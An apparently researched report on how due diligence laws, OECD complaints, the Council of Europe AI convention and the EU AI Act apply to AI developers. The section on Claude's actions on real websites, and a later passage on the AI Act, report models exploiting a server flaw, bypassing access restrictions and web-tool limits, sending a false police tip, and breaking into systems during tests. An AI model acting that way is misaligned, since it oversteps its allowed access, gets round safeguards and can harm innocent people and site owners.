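The best evidence on how ordinary companies respond to voluntary due diligence comes from Germany. In 2016 its government asked businesses with more than 500 employees to carry out human rights due diligence voluntarily, and said it would consider legislation if fewer than half were doing so by 2020. Its survey that year found that between 13 and 17 percent met the standard. Few of these companies made AI, and some may have done more than they could document, but the result was so far below the target that neither caveat matters much. Parliament made due diligence compulsory for large companies in 2021.

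## Due diligence laws and OECD complaints

Germany's 2021 law was part of a European move from voluntary to compulsory due diligence. France acted first, in 2017, four years after the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, many of whom made clothes for Western brands. The European Union followed in 2024. All three laws are based on the due diligence process in the Guiding Principles and add enforcement by a regulator, a court or both.

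### The EU directive and the 2026 cuts

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2024), usually called the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, requires member states to make very large companies find, prevent and remedy harm to human rights and the environment. The directive places no obligations on companies until national parliaments pass laws implementing it.

The directive's annex turns treaty articles into standards for companies. They include the rights to life and privacy in the ICCPR, fair wages in the economic and social covenant, and several articles of the Convention on the Rights of the Child. These standards apply regardless of which treaties the company's home state has ratified, so an American developer would have to respect the covenant's rules on wages even though the United States is not a party to it. Freedom of expression is not on the list, but the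 directive can still cover it if, among other conditions, the company could reasonably have foreseen the risk to it.

In February 2026 the EU sharply narrowed the directive as part of a package meant to simplify rules for business. According to Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I the European Union concludes CSDDD and CSRD reforms* (2026), the directive now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide revenue, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. For companies from outside the EU, the threshold rose from €450 million to €1.5 billion of revenue earned in the EU, regardless of how many people they employ.

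Member states must pass their laws by July 26, 2028, and companies must comply from July 26, 2029, two years later than the largest companies originally had to. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whereas the first version required states to set a maximum of at least 5 percent.

### Three developers against the thresholds

| Developer | What it must exceed | Published figures | Result |
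|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, parent of Google | €1.5 billion revenue in the EU | $102 billion in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2024 | Covered |
| OpenAI | €1.5 billion revenue in the EU | About $13 billion worldwide in 2025; no EU figure | Probably covered by 2029 |
| Mistral | 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion revenue worldwide | Under 1,000 employees and annualised revenue of about $400 million in early 2026 | Not covered |

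Alphabet does not publish a figure for the EU alone, but even a tenth of that regional total would be about six times the threshold.

OpenAI is a closer case. To reach the threshold in 2025, it would have needed to earn about 13 percent of its revenue in the EU. By the end of that year its annualised revenue had passed $20 billion, and at that level 9 percent is enough. ChatGPT's search feature alone had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, so OpenAI has probably passed the threshold already or soon will. A company must exceed it in two consecutive years. Because the test for foreign companies uses revenue from the year before the last one, the relevant years for July 2029 will probably be 2026 and 2027.

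Mistral meets neither threshold, and the staff threshold may keep it outside the law for a long time because AI laboratories earn a lot per employee. If Mistral's revenue rose to €3 billion with 2,000 staff, it would still have no obligations under it, while an American laboratory of the same size with 60 percent of its sales in the EU, or €1.8 billion, could be fined. DeepSeek is almost certainly outside the law too, because it gives its models away and earns little in the EU.

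### Harm from the use of a product

The directive is unclear about the effects a product has once people use it. An AI developer's worst effects on people are more often of this kind, whereas a clothing company's are usually in its supply chain.

The directive covers the operations of a company, its subsidiaries, and the business partners in its "chain of activities". Upstream, that chain includes anyone who helps develop the product, such as a contractor in Nairobi that labels training data. Downstream, it includes only partners that distribute, transport or store the product on the company's behalf. An employer that uses a model to rank job applicants does none of these things, so the directive does not require the developer to examine the employer's conduct.

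Allison-Hope and Pielemeier (2025), in *The Most Important Piece of Tech Regulation You've Never Heard Of*, argue that this limit matters less for technology companies than it seems to. It applies to business partners, and a person chatting with a bot is not one. Product design is part of a company's own operations, which the directive covers without any such limit. They also rely on European Commission guidance that tells companies to identify harm from the use of their products where it is linked to their own operations, and to change the design if necessary. BSR reads the guidance the same way.

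The drafting history suggests that the law does not cover product use. According to FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups, the drafts of the European Parliament and the member states' governments left out any explicit reference to it. The Commission's guidance is not binding, and a court could decide that lawmakers left product use out on purpose.

Allison-Hope and Pielemeier have the better argument where the developer runs the product itself. When a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager, the words come from a model that the developer trained and runs on its own servers, so it is hard to attribute the harm to someone else's operations. The argument is weaker where another company has downloaded an open model and altered it. The Commission could settle much of this in the guidelines it must publish by July 2027 on how companies should carry out due diligence. Human Rights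 Watch's *Robust Guidelines for EU Companies Vital to Accountability Law* (2026) announced a submission urging the Commission to make the guidelines strong.

The duties also cover training and internal use, because the definition of a company's own operations does not require a product to be on sale. Where another EU law, such as the AI Act, has more specific obligations with the same aims, those take precedence.

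### What a data labeller could do

Suppose a worker in Nairobi reads descriptions of child abuse all day, for less than a living wage, so that a model can learn to recognise them. Her employer is a contractor for a developer that the directive covers.

A complainant can go to the developer, which must have a complaints procedure and give reasons if it rejects her complaint. She can also send a "substantiated concern" to a supervisory authority in the EU without complaining to the developer first. The authority can demand documents, order the developer to change its conduct, impose a fine, and take interim measures if severe and irreparable harm is imminent. If it does nothing and she has a legitimate interest under national law, she can ask a court to review its inaction. These remedies are considerably stronger than those a UN committee could give her.

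Compensation is harder to get. A developer must provide a remedy only for harm that it caused, alone or jointly, and it will argue that the contractor alone set the wages. The worker would reply that the developer paid the contractor too little to make decent wages possible.

The 2026 amendment to the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive weakened the position of victims seeking damages in court. The original directive required every member state to make companies liable for damage caused by intentional or negligent breaches. The EU deleted that rule, so victims now depend on the general law of the country where they sue. It also deleted their right to authorise a union or campaign group to sue for them, and a rule that would have made courts apply the directive's liability provisions even when foreign law governed the rest of the claim. A court may therefore apply Kenyan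 law to an injury in Kenya. Victims who do have a claim still have at least five years to bring it, and the court can order the developer to hand over evidence.

An American developer that ignores a fine risks having its European assets seized, a serious threat to Alphabet but a smaller one to a company with few assets there. Political pressure may weaken enforcement before it begins. García Esteban (2026) points out in *EU Trade Deals Must Uphold The Due Diligence Rules Europe Passed* that the EU promised the United States in a trade deal not to let the directive unduly restrict transatlantic trade, and that new Chinese rules limit the supply chain information companies can collect.

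### France's duty of vigilance

The French law already applies, and French courts have begun to apply it. According to Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026), it covers companies headquartered in France with at least 5,000 employees there or 10,000 worldwide. They must publish and carry out a "vigilance plan" that identifies the risks of serious harm from their own activities and those of their subsidiaries and regular suppliers, and sets out measures to prevent that harm.

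There is no regulator, but anyone with a legal interest in the matter can send the company a formal notice. If the company has not complied after three months, they can ask the Paris court to order compliance, with a penalty for each day of delay. Victims can also claim damages for harm that a proper plan would have prevented.

For several years judges dismissed most cases on procedural grounds, for example because the company had published a new plan after receiving notice. In December 2023 the Paris court ordered La Poste, the postal company, to improve its plan after a union complained about the treatment of subcontracted workers. An appeal court upheld the ruling in 2025. Two judgments from 2026 go further.

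The first concerned the cosmetics group Yves Rocher, whose Turkish subsidiary dismissed workers in 2018 after they joined a union. In its *Jugement du 12 mars 2026 dans l'affaire dite « Yves Rocher »* (2026), the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris found that the parent company's plans had not analysed the risks in its subsidiaries at all, and held it liable. The court rejected the company's argument that Turkish time limits barred the claim, because it considered that the French legislature meant its law to apply to harm abroad. The EU has just removed a rule of this kind from its directive. The nine workers who could still claim received only €8,000 between them, and the union received €40,000. Another 72 workers had already accepted a settlement and got nothing more.

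The second was the climate case against TotalEnergies, which campaign groups and the city of Paris had begun in 2020. In June 2026 the court gave the oil company six months to add emissions from customers' use of its fuel to its plan. Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Jugement du 25 juin 2026* (2026) states that judges can check whether a company's measures are reasonable and match the risks it has mapped, but the court refused to set an emissions target. TotalEnergies has appealed, though it must comply in the meantime, and the case returns to court on January 21, 2027.

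NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *TotalEnergies* (2026) suggests that the ruling could extend to any company whose customers generate significant emissions with its products. The ruling is less useful for other AI harms. The court stressed that selling a barrel of oil inevitably leads to someone burning it. Releasing a chatbot does not inevitably lead to a particular case of fraud or harassment. But the judges also gave weight to the company's influence over the harm, and a developer that can change its model's behaviour overnight has more influence than an oil company.

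A settlement involving Idemia, a French biometric identification company, is closer to AI. The Kenya Human Rights Commission and two other groups sued Idemia over equipment it had supplied for Kenya's national digital identity system, which they feared would exclude people who already struggled to get identity papers. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenyan NGOs and IDEMIA settle over digital ID systems human rights risks* reports that Idemia agreed to add stronger safeguards to its vigilance plan against harm from governments' use of its products. The process began with a formal notice in January 2021, according to the Kenya Human Rights Commission's *NGOs and IDEMIA agree to vigilance plan improvements in settlement*, and the Kenyan government was never a party.

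No leading developer of general-purpose models is a likely defendant under this law. Mistral is too small, and the American companies are not headquartered in France. Their contractors are more exposed. Teleperformance, a French company with hundreds of thousands of employees, some of whom moderate content and label data for technology companies, received a formal notice in July 2019, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France* (2019). A large French bank that regularly buys a developer's model would also have to consider the developer as a supplier, and could ask for test results before signing.

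### Germany's supply chain law

The German law has a lower threshold. Since 2024 it has applied to companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany, including foreign companies with a branch there. Amazon, which develops AI models, has tens of thousands of employees in the country, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral have far too few for the law to apply.

The content of Germany's supply chain law suits AI less well. The rights it lists mostly concern work, such as child labour, safety, unions and pay, and it follows a product only as far as delivery to the customer. A data labeller could use it, but a teacher defamed by a chatbot could not. People whose rights a company has violated can require the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control to look into a substantiated complaint, and fines for large companies can reach 2 percent of annual revenue. The law creates no right to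 damages, so a German union or campaign group can run a victim's lawsuit only under another law.

The German government has been loosening its supply chain law. In September 2025 the cabinet approved a bill to abolish the reporting duty and keep fines only for serious violations, and the federal office that enforces the law announced that it would stop checking companies' reports. The governing parties have agreed to replace the law with one that carries out the EU due diligence directive. If they adopt the directive's threshold of 5,000 employees, the new law will not cover many companies that are covered now. The EU does not require this, since the amended directive lets member states cover smaller companies too.

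### The OECD Guidelines and AI

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, first issued its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises in 1976. About fifty governments have adopted them, including those of the United States, Britain, France, Canada, South Korea and Israel, but not China or the United Arab Emirates. Governments that adopt the Guidelines must set up a complaints office, called a National Contact Point, to help settle disputes with companies, but the Guidelines do not bind the companies themselves.

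In 2023 governments revised the science and technology chapter of the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises to recommend that companies carry out due diligence on the harm their technology may do, including through how they collect and use data. The recommendation also covers how customers use a product, which is the most important issue for a chatbot, and it is clearer on this point than the EU directive.

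The OECD (2026) then published *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which applies its usual six steps to companies that develop or use AI. The steps are nearly the same as those in the Guiding Principles, except that remedy is a separate step. The OECD argues that its approach fills gaps in how other AI risk frameworks handle remedy and consultation with affected people. Australia's contact point, AusNCP, calls it the most comprehensive AI risk management guidance available in its notice *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. But OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups that had lobbied for two years for a strong text, objects in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that the final version does not identify the many risks that AI poses to people and the environment. That omission will make complaints harder, because a contact point will have no official list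 of risks to compare with a developer's own assessment.

### How a complaint proceeds

Anyone with a legitimate interest, including a union or campaign group, can file a complaint without going to court first. Complaints normally go to the contact point of the country where the harm happened. Kenya has not adopted the OECD Guidelines, so the labeller in Nairobi would file with the contact point in the developer's home state.

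The office first decides whether the complaint deserves further examination, a step that should take about three months. If it does, the office offers mediation, which either side can refuse. If they reach an agreement, the case ends. If not, the office publishes a final statement, usually with recommendations, and may check later whether the company followed them. Some offices, including the British one, also state whether the company breached the Guidelines. The American office, which is in the State Department, does not, so a complaint there against OpenAI or Anthropic could end without any finding if the company declined to talk.

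Complaints against technology companies have had mixed results. In 2013 Privacy International and other groups complained to the British office about Gamma International, whose FinFisher spyware had turned up on the devices of Bahraini activists. After mediation failed, the office could not establish whether Gamma had supplied Bahrain, but it concluded that the company had not met the Guidelines' standards on human rights policy and due diligence. It had no power to order a remedy, and the activists received no compensation.

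In July 2021 SOMO, a Dutch research group, complained to Norway's OECD National Contact Point on behalf of 474 organisations in Myanmar. They feared that the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor would expose its customers' data to the military by selling its Myanmar business. The contact point took the case but had no power to pause the sale, which Telenor completed in March 2022. The two sides signed a memorandum in October 2022, seven months after the buyer had taken control of the records. An AI developer could likewise release a model while a complaint about it was still in mediation.

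The successful case is Teleperformance. In 2020 the union federation UNI and French unions complained to the French office that handles OECD complaints about working conditions during the pandemic, and in 2021 the office recommended stronger due diligence and better respect for union rights. The company signed a global agreement with UNI in December 2022. Three weeks earlier, its share price had fallen by about a third in a day after Colombia's government announced an investigation into its treatment of content moderators. The complaint had given both sides terms to work from, but the company probably signed when it did because investors were alarmed.

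Mediation tends to work when a company has something to lose by refusing and can fix the problem without serious damage to its business. A developer could meet a demand for better pay and union access for data labellers on those terms, but not a demand to delete a trained model. A developer that is also defending lawsuits will be wary of admitting anything. In 2015 OECD Watch reviewed 250 complaints from communities and campaign groups and found that only 35 had produced any remedy. Governments could penalise companies more heavily for refusing. Canada, for example, can withdraw its trade support abroad from a company that does not take part in good faith, but that would matter little to a developer that sells its models online and seldom needs an embassy's help.

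## The Council of Europe convention on AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the European Union, wrote the first binding treaty devoted to AI. The treaty is a framework convention, so it sets broad principles and leaves the details to each party. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and deals with AI in both companies and governments. It is not yet in force. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, it had 21 signatories on October 23, 2026, and only the European Union had ratified it.

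The Council of Europe (2024) opened the treaty for signature in Vilnius. The treaty requires five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council, and takes effect on the first day of the month after another three months have passed. If the last necessary ratification came on December 10, 2026, the treaty would take effect on April 1, 2027. It cannot have taken effect in November 2025, as some websites state, because nobody had ratified it by then.

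The EU ratified on May 15, 2026. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU counts towards the five ratifications the convention needs to enter into force, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because it is not a member. None of its 27 member states has signed separately. Unless one does, the three must come from the 15 other Council members that have signed, including the United Kingdom and San Marino. Moldova, Canada and Israel told a Council committee in April that they were working to speed up ratification, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026). Even if all three ratified, the total would be four, and only Moldova would count towards the three Council members.

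Of the countries where large AI developers are based, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel have signed the convention, and France takes part through the EU. China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates did not take part in the negotiations, so they need an invitation to join. The Council of Europe can issue one only once the treaty is in force and every party agrees.

### What parties would have to do

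The treaty's duties fall on states and the EU. Each party is responsible for addressing the risks of AI, although European Interest's account of the vote describes companies as responsible. Most articles require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures that secure a principle, such as human dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy or reliability. Because a party can "maintain" measures, a government that thinks its existing laws are good enough need not pass new ones. The explanatory report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) is the best guide to what the drafters meant, though it is not an authoritative interpretation. According to the report, measures can include non-binding guidance, and the drafters did not intend to create new human rights.

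Articles 14 and 15 concern remedies. Each party must ensure that people can complain to a competent authority. It must also ensure that AI systems that could significantly affect human rights are documented, and that the bodies entitled to see this information receive it. Where appropriate, the people affected should get enough of the information to contest a decision that relied on the system. Parties should also try to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system.

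This duty would help the teacher in Winnipeg whom a chatbot falsely describes as a convicted criminal, because her main difficulty was that neither she nor the Canadian regulator could see the developer's records. However, the duty applies only to the extent that a party's other international obligations already require a remedy, and each party decides which systems have a significant effect.

Article 16 requires parties to have measures to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including testing before first use where appropriate. Each party must also "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that finds emotion-reading software in schools incompatible with human rights must therefore consider a ban, but the treaty does not require one.

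Each party must give one or more independent national bodies the powers and resources to oversee compliance. Each party must also report on its own record to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference is a meeting of governments that can discuss problems, hold public hearings and make recommendations. Parties that disagree about the treaty must negotiate or find another peaceful way to settle the matter.

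The convention has no court and no procedure for individual complaints. If a party's regulator ignored complaints about a hiring model, the applicants could not take the matter to the Conference of the Parties, though a campaign group might persuade a government to raise it there. The European Court of Human Rights is a more promising route. Its judgments bind states, and it often consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights.

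### How the direct rules for companies disappeared

The first public draft, from June 2022, applied to AI activities whether a public body or a company carried them out. It also gave people specific rights, including access to records, review by a human and notice that they were talking to an AI system. A new draft in July 2023 dropped the direct coverage of companies and most of these rights, and neither returned in the final text, which the Council adopted in May 2024 (Stoyanova 2025, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

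Press reports from the time describe the United States as wanting a treaty for public bodies, with each state free to extend it to companies. There was a reasonable case for this, since human rights treaties normally bind states, the United States had no general AI law through which to carry out wider duties, and a treaty without the United States would have missed most of the leading developers. A feasibility study that a Council committee published in December 2020 had already made similar arguments for a loose "framework" treaty, suggesting that detailed rules would be premature, that states would join more readily without them, and that rigid rules could hold back innovation.

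The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, reportedly wanted the treaty to cover companies in line with the EU's own AI Act. Other countries would then have had to impose some of the obligations that companies in Europe were about to face. Civil society groups argued that a treaty on AI and human rights made little sense if governments could leave out the companies that build most of the systems. They also objected to the negotiating process. The committee had 68 civil society and industry representatives as observers, but the drafting group met in private, and Euractiv reported that the United States had got non-governmental organisations excluded from the drafting.

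It is hard to establish how much the United States alone changed the text. Governments' positions remain confidential, and the committee's secretariat refused Stoyanova's request for them in 2025. The direct rules disappeared after the drafting moved behind closed doors, which fits the critics' account but does not prove it. The concession has achieved little so far, because the United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

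Stoyanova argues that the treaty's abstract language does not necessarily weaken its obligations, since human rights law can give that language specific meaning. The argument would be more convincing if a court had the power to interpret the treaty. Without one, each government mostly decides for itself what the treaty requires.

### Norway, Ukraine and the EU choose differently

Article 3(1) is a compromise over how the convention covers private companies. Under subparagraph (a), the convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, so it would cover a developer that runs a benefits chatbot for a ministry. Under subparagraph (b), a party must "address risks and impacts" from all other private AI, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". The party must declare its choice when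 it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time.

Three of the 21 signatories have made a declaration.

| Signatory | Declared approach to companies | Likely effect on a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Norway (not ratified) | Apply the principles and obligations to private actors | Norwegian law would have to cover remedies and risk management for companies |
| Ukraine (not ratified) | Take other appropriate measures, without naming them | Could be a new law, existing law or a voluntary code |
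| European Union (ratified) | Apply the principles and obligations through the AI Act to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI in the EU | Little beyond what EU law already requires |

According to the explanatory report, "other appropriate measures" can include voluntary ones, though the drafters expected governments that chose this option to develop their approach over time. Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart, since both leave a government free to choose its methods. They could still lead to different results for the teacher in Winnipeg. If Canada took Norway's approach, it would have to make sure an authority could obtain the developer's documentation. If it took Ukraine's, it could cite its 2023 voluntary code on generative AI. The teacher could not sue the developer under the convention itself in either case.

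### Development is missing from the EU's declaration

The convention covers an AI system's whole life cycle. The explanatory report's examples of life-cycle activities include design, data collection, model building and testing. The EU's declaration mentions only placing AI systems on the market, making them available and using them. Read narrowly, the declaration does not commit the EU to applying the convention when a company collects personal data and trains a model in Paris.

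That reading is probably too narrow. The EU's words about the market can describe companies rather than activities, so a company that sells AI in the EU would be covered in everything it does, including development. A declaration is also only a statement of how a party will meet its duty. That duty covers risks from the whole life cycle of AI systems, and the treaty forbids reservations, with one exception for federal states. If the EU left AI development entirely unregulated, it would be in breach whatever its declaration said.

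The explanatory report adds that once a company releases a system, the system's design and development should in principle comply too. A regulator could therefore ask about training data after the release. The main gap is a model that a company trains but neither releases nor uses in the EU. If the training takes place in the EU, EU data protection law still applies to any personal data used. However, the declaration says only that other EU law "may also apply", so the EU has not clearly committed to implementing the convention through data protection law.

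A draft EU decision on ratification, in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025), provides for the EU to implement the treaty exclusively through EU law, so ratification adds almost nothing to developers' existing obligations. But the treaty might make that law harder to weaken. Once the treaty is in force, if the EU repealed large parts of the AI Act, it would have to show the other parties that it was still addressing the risks. However, the EU could also amend its declaration, or leave the treaty a few months after giving notice.

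### Exemptions for security, defence and research

Matters of national defence fall outside the convention. A party also need not apply it to AI activities that protect its national security, whether an agency or a company carries them out, though these must still comply with international human rights law. OpenAI's work for the Pentagon would therefore be outside the treaty even if the United States ratified it. The same model would be covered when a hospital used it, because the exemption depends on what the AI is used for. Ordinary police work also stays within the treaty unless national security is at stake. A government that stretched "national security" to include the surveillance of protesters would answer only to its own institutions and to the other parties.

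The research exemption in Article 3(3) matters more to developers. The convention does not apply to research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The treaty does not define "available for use". A developer might give a new model to its own engineers six months before customers see it, and could argue that the model is still in development during that time. The better view is that a system hundreds of employees rely on for daily work is available for use, at least to them. The drafters did not use the EU law phrase "placed on the market", which would have excluded internal use much more clearly.

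### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of incident that provide a practical test of the exemption. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has since cut off live web access for internal evaluations.

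If the United States were a party and had chosen to apply the convention to companies, Anthropic could not rely on the exemption for research on systems not yet available for use when a model was already on sale. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune, 2026) describes such a case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Customers had been using Haiku 4.5 since October 2025, so it was already available for use, whatever Anthropic's staff were doing with it that day.

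Unreleased models are harder to classify. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that models including an internal research model had gained unauthorised access to real systems during pre-release tests. The exemption would depend on whether the testing had the "potential to interfere" with rights. Because potential is enough, a developer could not defend itself by showing that the actual impact was minimal. A false tip could send police to an innocent person's home, and restricted data may include people's private records. Shortening a link, by contrast, does not in itself threaten anyone's rights.

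The same experiment could be exempt in a sealed test environment but covered by the convention on the open internet. This gives developers a sensible incentive to test in sealed environments, and Anthropic's decision to cut off web access would have brought much of its later testing back within the exemption.

Even where the convention applied, Anthropic would face no penalty under it. The United States would have to address the risk, and if it chose "other appropriate measures", it could cite the company's own investigation as one of them. The clearest gain would come from Article 25, under which parties share relevant information about AI risks, including risks from research and the private sector. The research exemption does not remove this duty. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the agencies involved. If the treaty were in force, the American government would be expected,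 "as appropriate", to tell other parties what it had learned.

### What the American signature means

The Biden administration signed the convention on September 5, 2024, the day it opened for signature. As a signatory, the United States has only a good-faith duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. This duty is so general that failing to regulate AI would hardly breach it. A government can end the duty by announcing that it does not intend to ratify, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The Dutch register still listed the American signature in October 2026.

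Like 17 other signatories, the United States made no declaration about companies and can wait until ratification to do so. Ratification would normally need the Senate's consent. A president could also try to accept the treaty without the Senate if existing federal law were enough to carry it out, as President Obama did with a UN treaty on mercury in 2013. This route is legally plausible because the convention lets parties "maintain" the measures they already have.

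American ratification would probably change little for OpenAI or Anthropic. The government could choose to address companies through "other appropriate measures" and make those measures voluntary. It could also use the exception for federal states, under which the treaty would bind the federal government, which would only have to recommend it to states such as California in matters that they control. The main new obligation would be to report to the other governments on how it deals with the risks of private AI, which might be embarrassing if it had done very little.

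### The HUDERIA assessment method

The Council has also produced HUDERIA, a method for carrying out the risk assessments that the convention requires. It covers the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and their impact on them. HUDERIA is guidance, so parties can use another method.

Suppose a city wants to buy a chatbot that advises people on housing benefit. Staff begin with a context-based risk analysis, which looks at who will use the chatbot, what it will do and what could go wrong, and they use it to decide how thorough the assessment needs to be. They then consult people the chatbot could affect, such as claimants who do not speak the local language well. Next they assess how serious each possible harm is, how many people it would affect, how reversible it is and how likely it is. Wrongly telling a tenant that she does not qualify is more serious than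 giving her the wrong opening time, because she may lose her home. Finally, the city plans how to reduce the risks, for example by having an official check every negative answer, and repeats the assessment when the supplier changes the model.

This is close to due diligence under the UN Guiding Principles. The main addition is that HUDERIA also covers harm to democracy and the rule of law. For example, a chatbot that slightly favours one party in its answers about an election may not violate any single voter's rights, but it could influence the result.

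HUDERIA suits the city better than the developer, because it begins with a context and a general-purpose model has thousands of them. The Council of Europe reports that its committee on digital technology, which has been working on this problem, adopted guidance in October 2026 on who is responsible for what during an AI project, together with a component on consulting affected people. The committee is also drafting guidelines for public buyers, which may do more to influence developers than the rest of HUDERIA. If the city writes the assessment into its contract, it can go to court when the supplier refuses to provide test results.

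### The agreement with Microsoft

Microsoft and the Council of Europe signed an AI cooperation agreement in Strasbourg in October 2026 (Daws, 2026, *Council of Europe and Microsoft sign AI cooperation agreement*). The Council describes it as a framework for promoting human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2026).

The agreement does not make Microsoft a party to the AI convention, which only states and the EU can join. It continues an older approach, as Microsoft and other technology companies exchanged letters with the Council on cooperation in 2017. In an October 2025 speech, the Council of Europe (2025) offered companies practical tools and a trusted forum for making their AI safe, and reported that companies wanted regular workshops and guides.

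Such cooperation could have some effect if Microsoft used HUDERIA on its own products or asked the developers whose models it sells for similar assessments. But people harmed by a Microsoft product would not normally gain a right to enforce an agreement between the company and the Council.

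## European regulators: the AI Act and data protection law

The EU has promised to carry out the AI convention through its existing AI Act of 2024. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is similarly linked to an older Council of Europe treaty. Under either law, a European regulator can issue orders to OpenAI or xAI and fine them for disobeying, which no UN committee or rapporteur can do.

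### What a developer owes under the AI Act

Most of the AI Act deals with AI systems with a particular use, such as software that ranks job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, and since August 2, 2025 it has applied to any company that puts one on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The developer must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Models put on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

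The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 percent of that during training, so 10,000 of them would pass the threshold in about 29 days. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass it, which may be while training is still running. It can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. Unless it succeeds, it must test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

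The Act covers only some internal use of AI models. According to its preamble, a model that a developer uses purely for internal processes does not count as being on the market if the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. It is debatable whether an unreleased model that writes much of a company's code meets those conditions.

### Fundamental rights in the code of practice

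The Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious harm to fundamental rights, the EU's term for the human rights in its own Charter. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that gives the details, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter requires every signatory with a model above the threshold to analyse four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Fundamental rights are instead one of five broad categories in which the developer must look for further systemic risks, and privacy and non-discrimination appear there only as examples. If a developer records its reasons for thinking that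 its model's racial bias is not a systemic risk, the chapter probably requires nothing more of it on that bias.

Campaign groups objected to this during the drafting. The defence is that the four chosen risks could each harm enormous numbers of people, and that existing laws already cover discrimination and privacy. That defence has some merit, but limiting the code to these risks means it adds little protection for the job applicant or the defamed teacher.

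Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025.

### The Commission's powers and what it has done with them

For the first year the Commission could not enforce any of these duties. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, order the developer to correct a problem and impose fines. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business press, lists these powers article by article. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

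The Commission could fine OpenAI at most about $390 million in 2026, which is 3% of its 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. The maximum for Alphabet, which reported about $403 billion in revenue for 2025, is about $12 billion. Either fine would equal about eleven days of the company's sales. For a developer with less than €500 million in revenue, as Mistral still had in early 2026, the maximum is €15 million.

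An order to take a model off the market could cost the developer far more than the fine. It would work well for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, since the developer can quickly cut off European customers, but much less well for an open model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

The Commission first used its powers on August 24, three weeks after getting them. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, describes formal requests for information, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the questions covered safety, cybersecurity and copyright, but she did not name the companies.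 A developer can be fined just for answering with incomplete or misleading information.

The requests followed a July incident in which two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face from within a test. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on September 11 that it was "high time" for developers to "get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in public over specific incidents.

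So the known enforcement consists of questions and a warning. That is not bad for four months, but the Commission has limited means to go further. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### What a person can do under the AI Act

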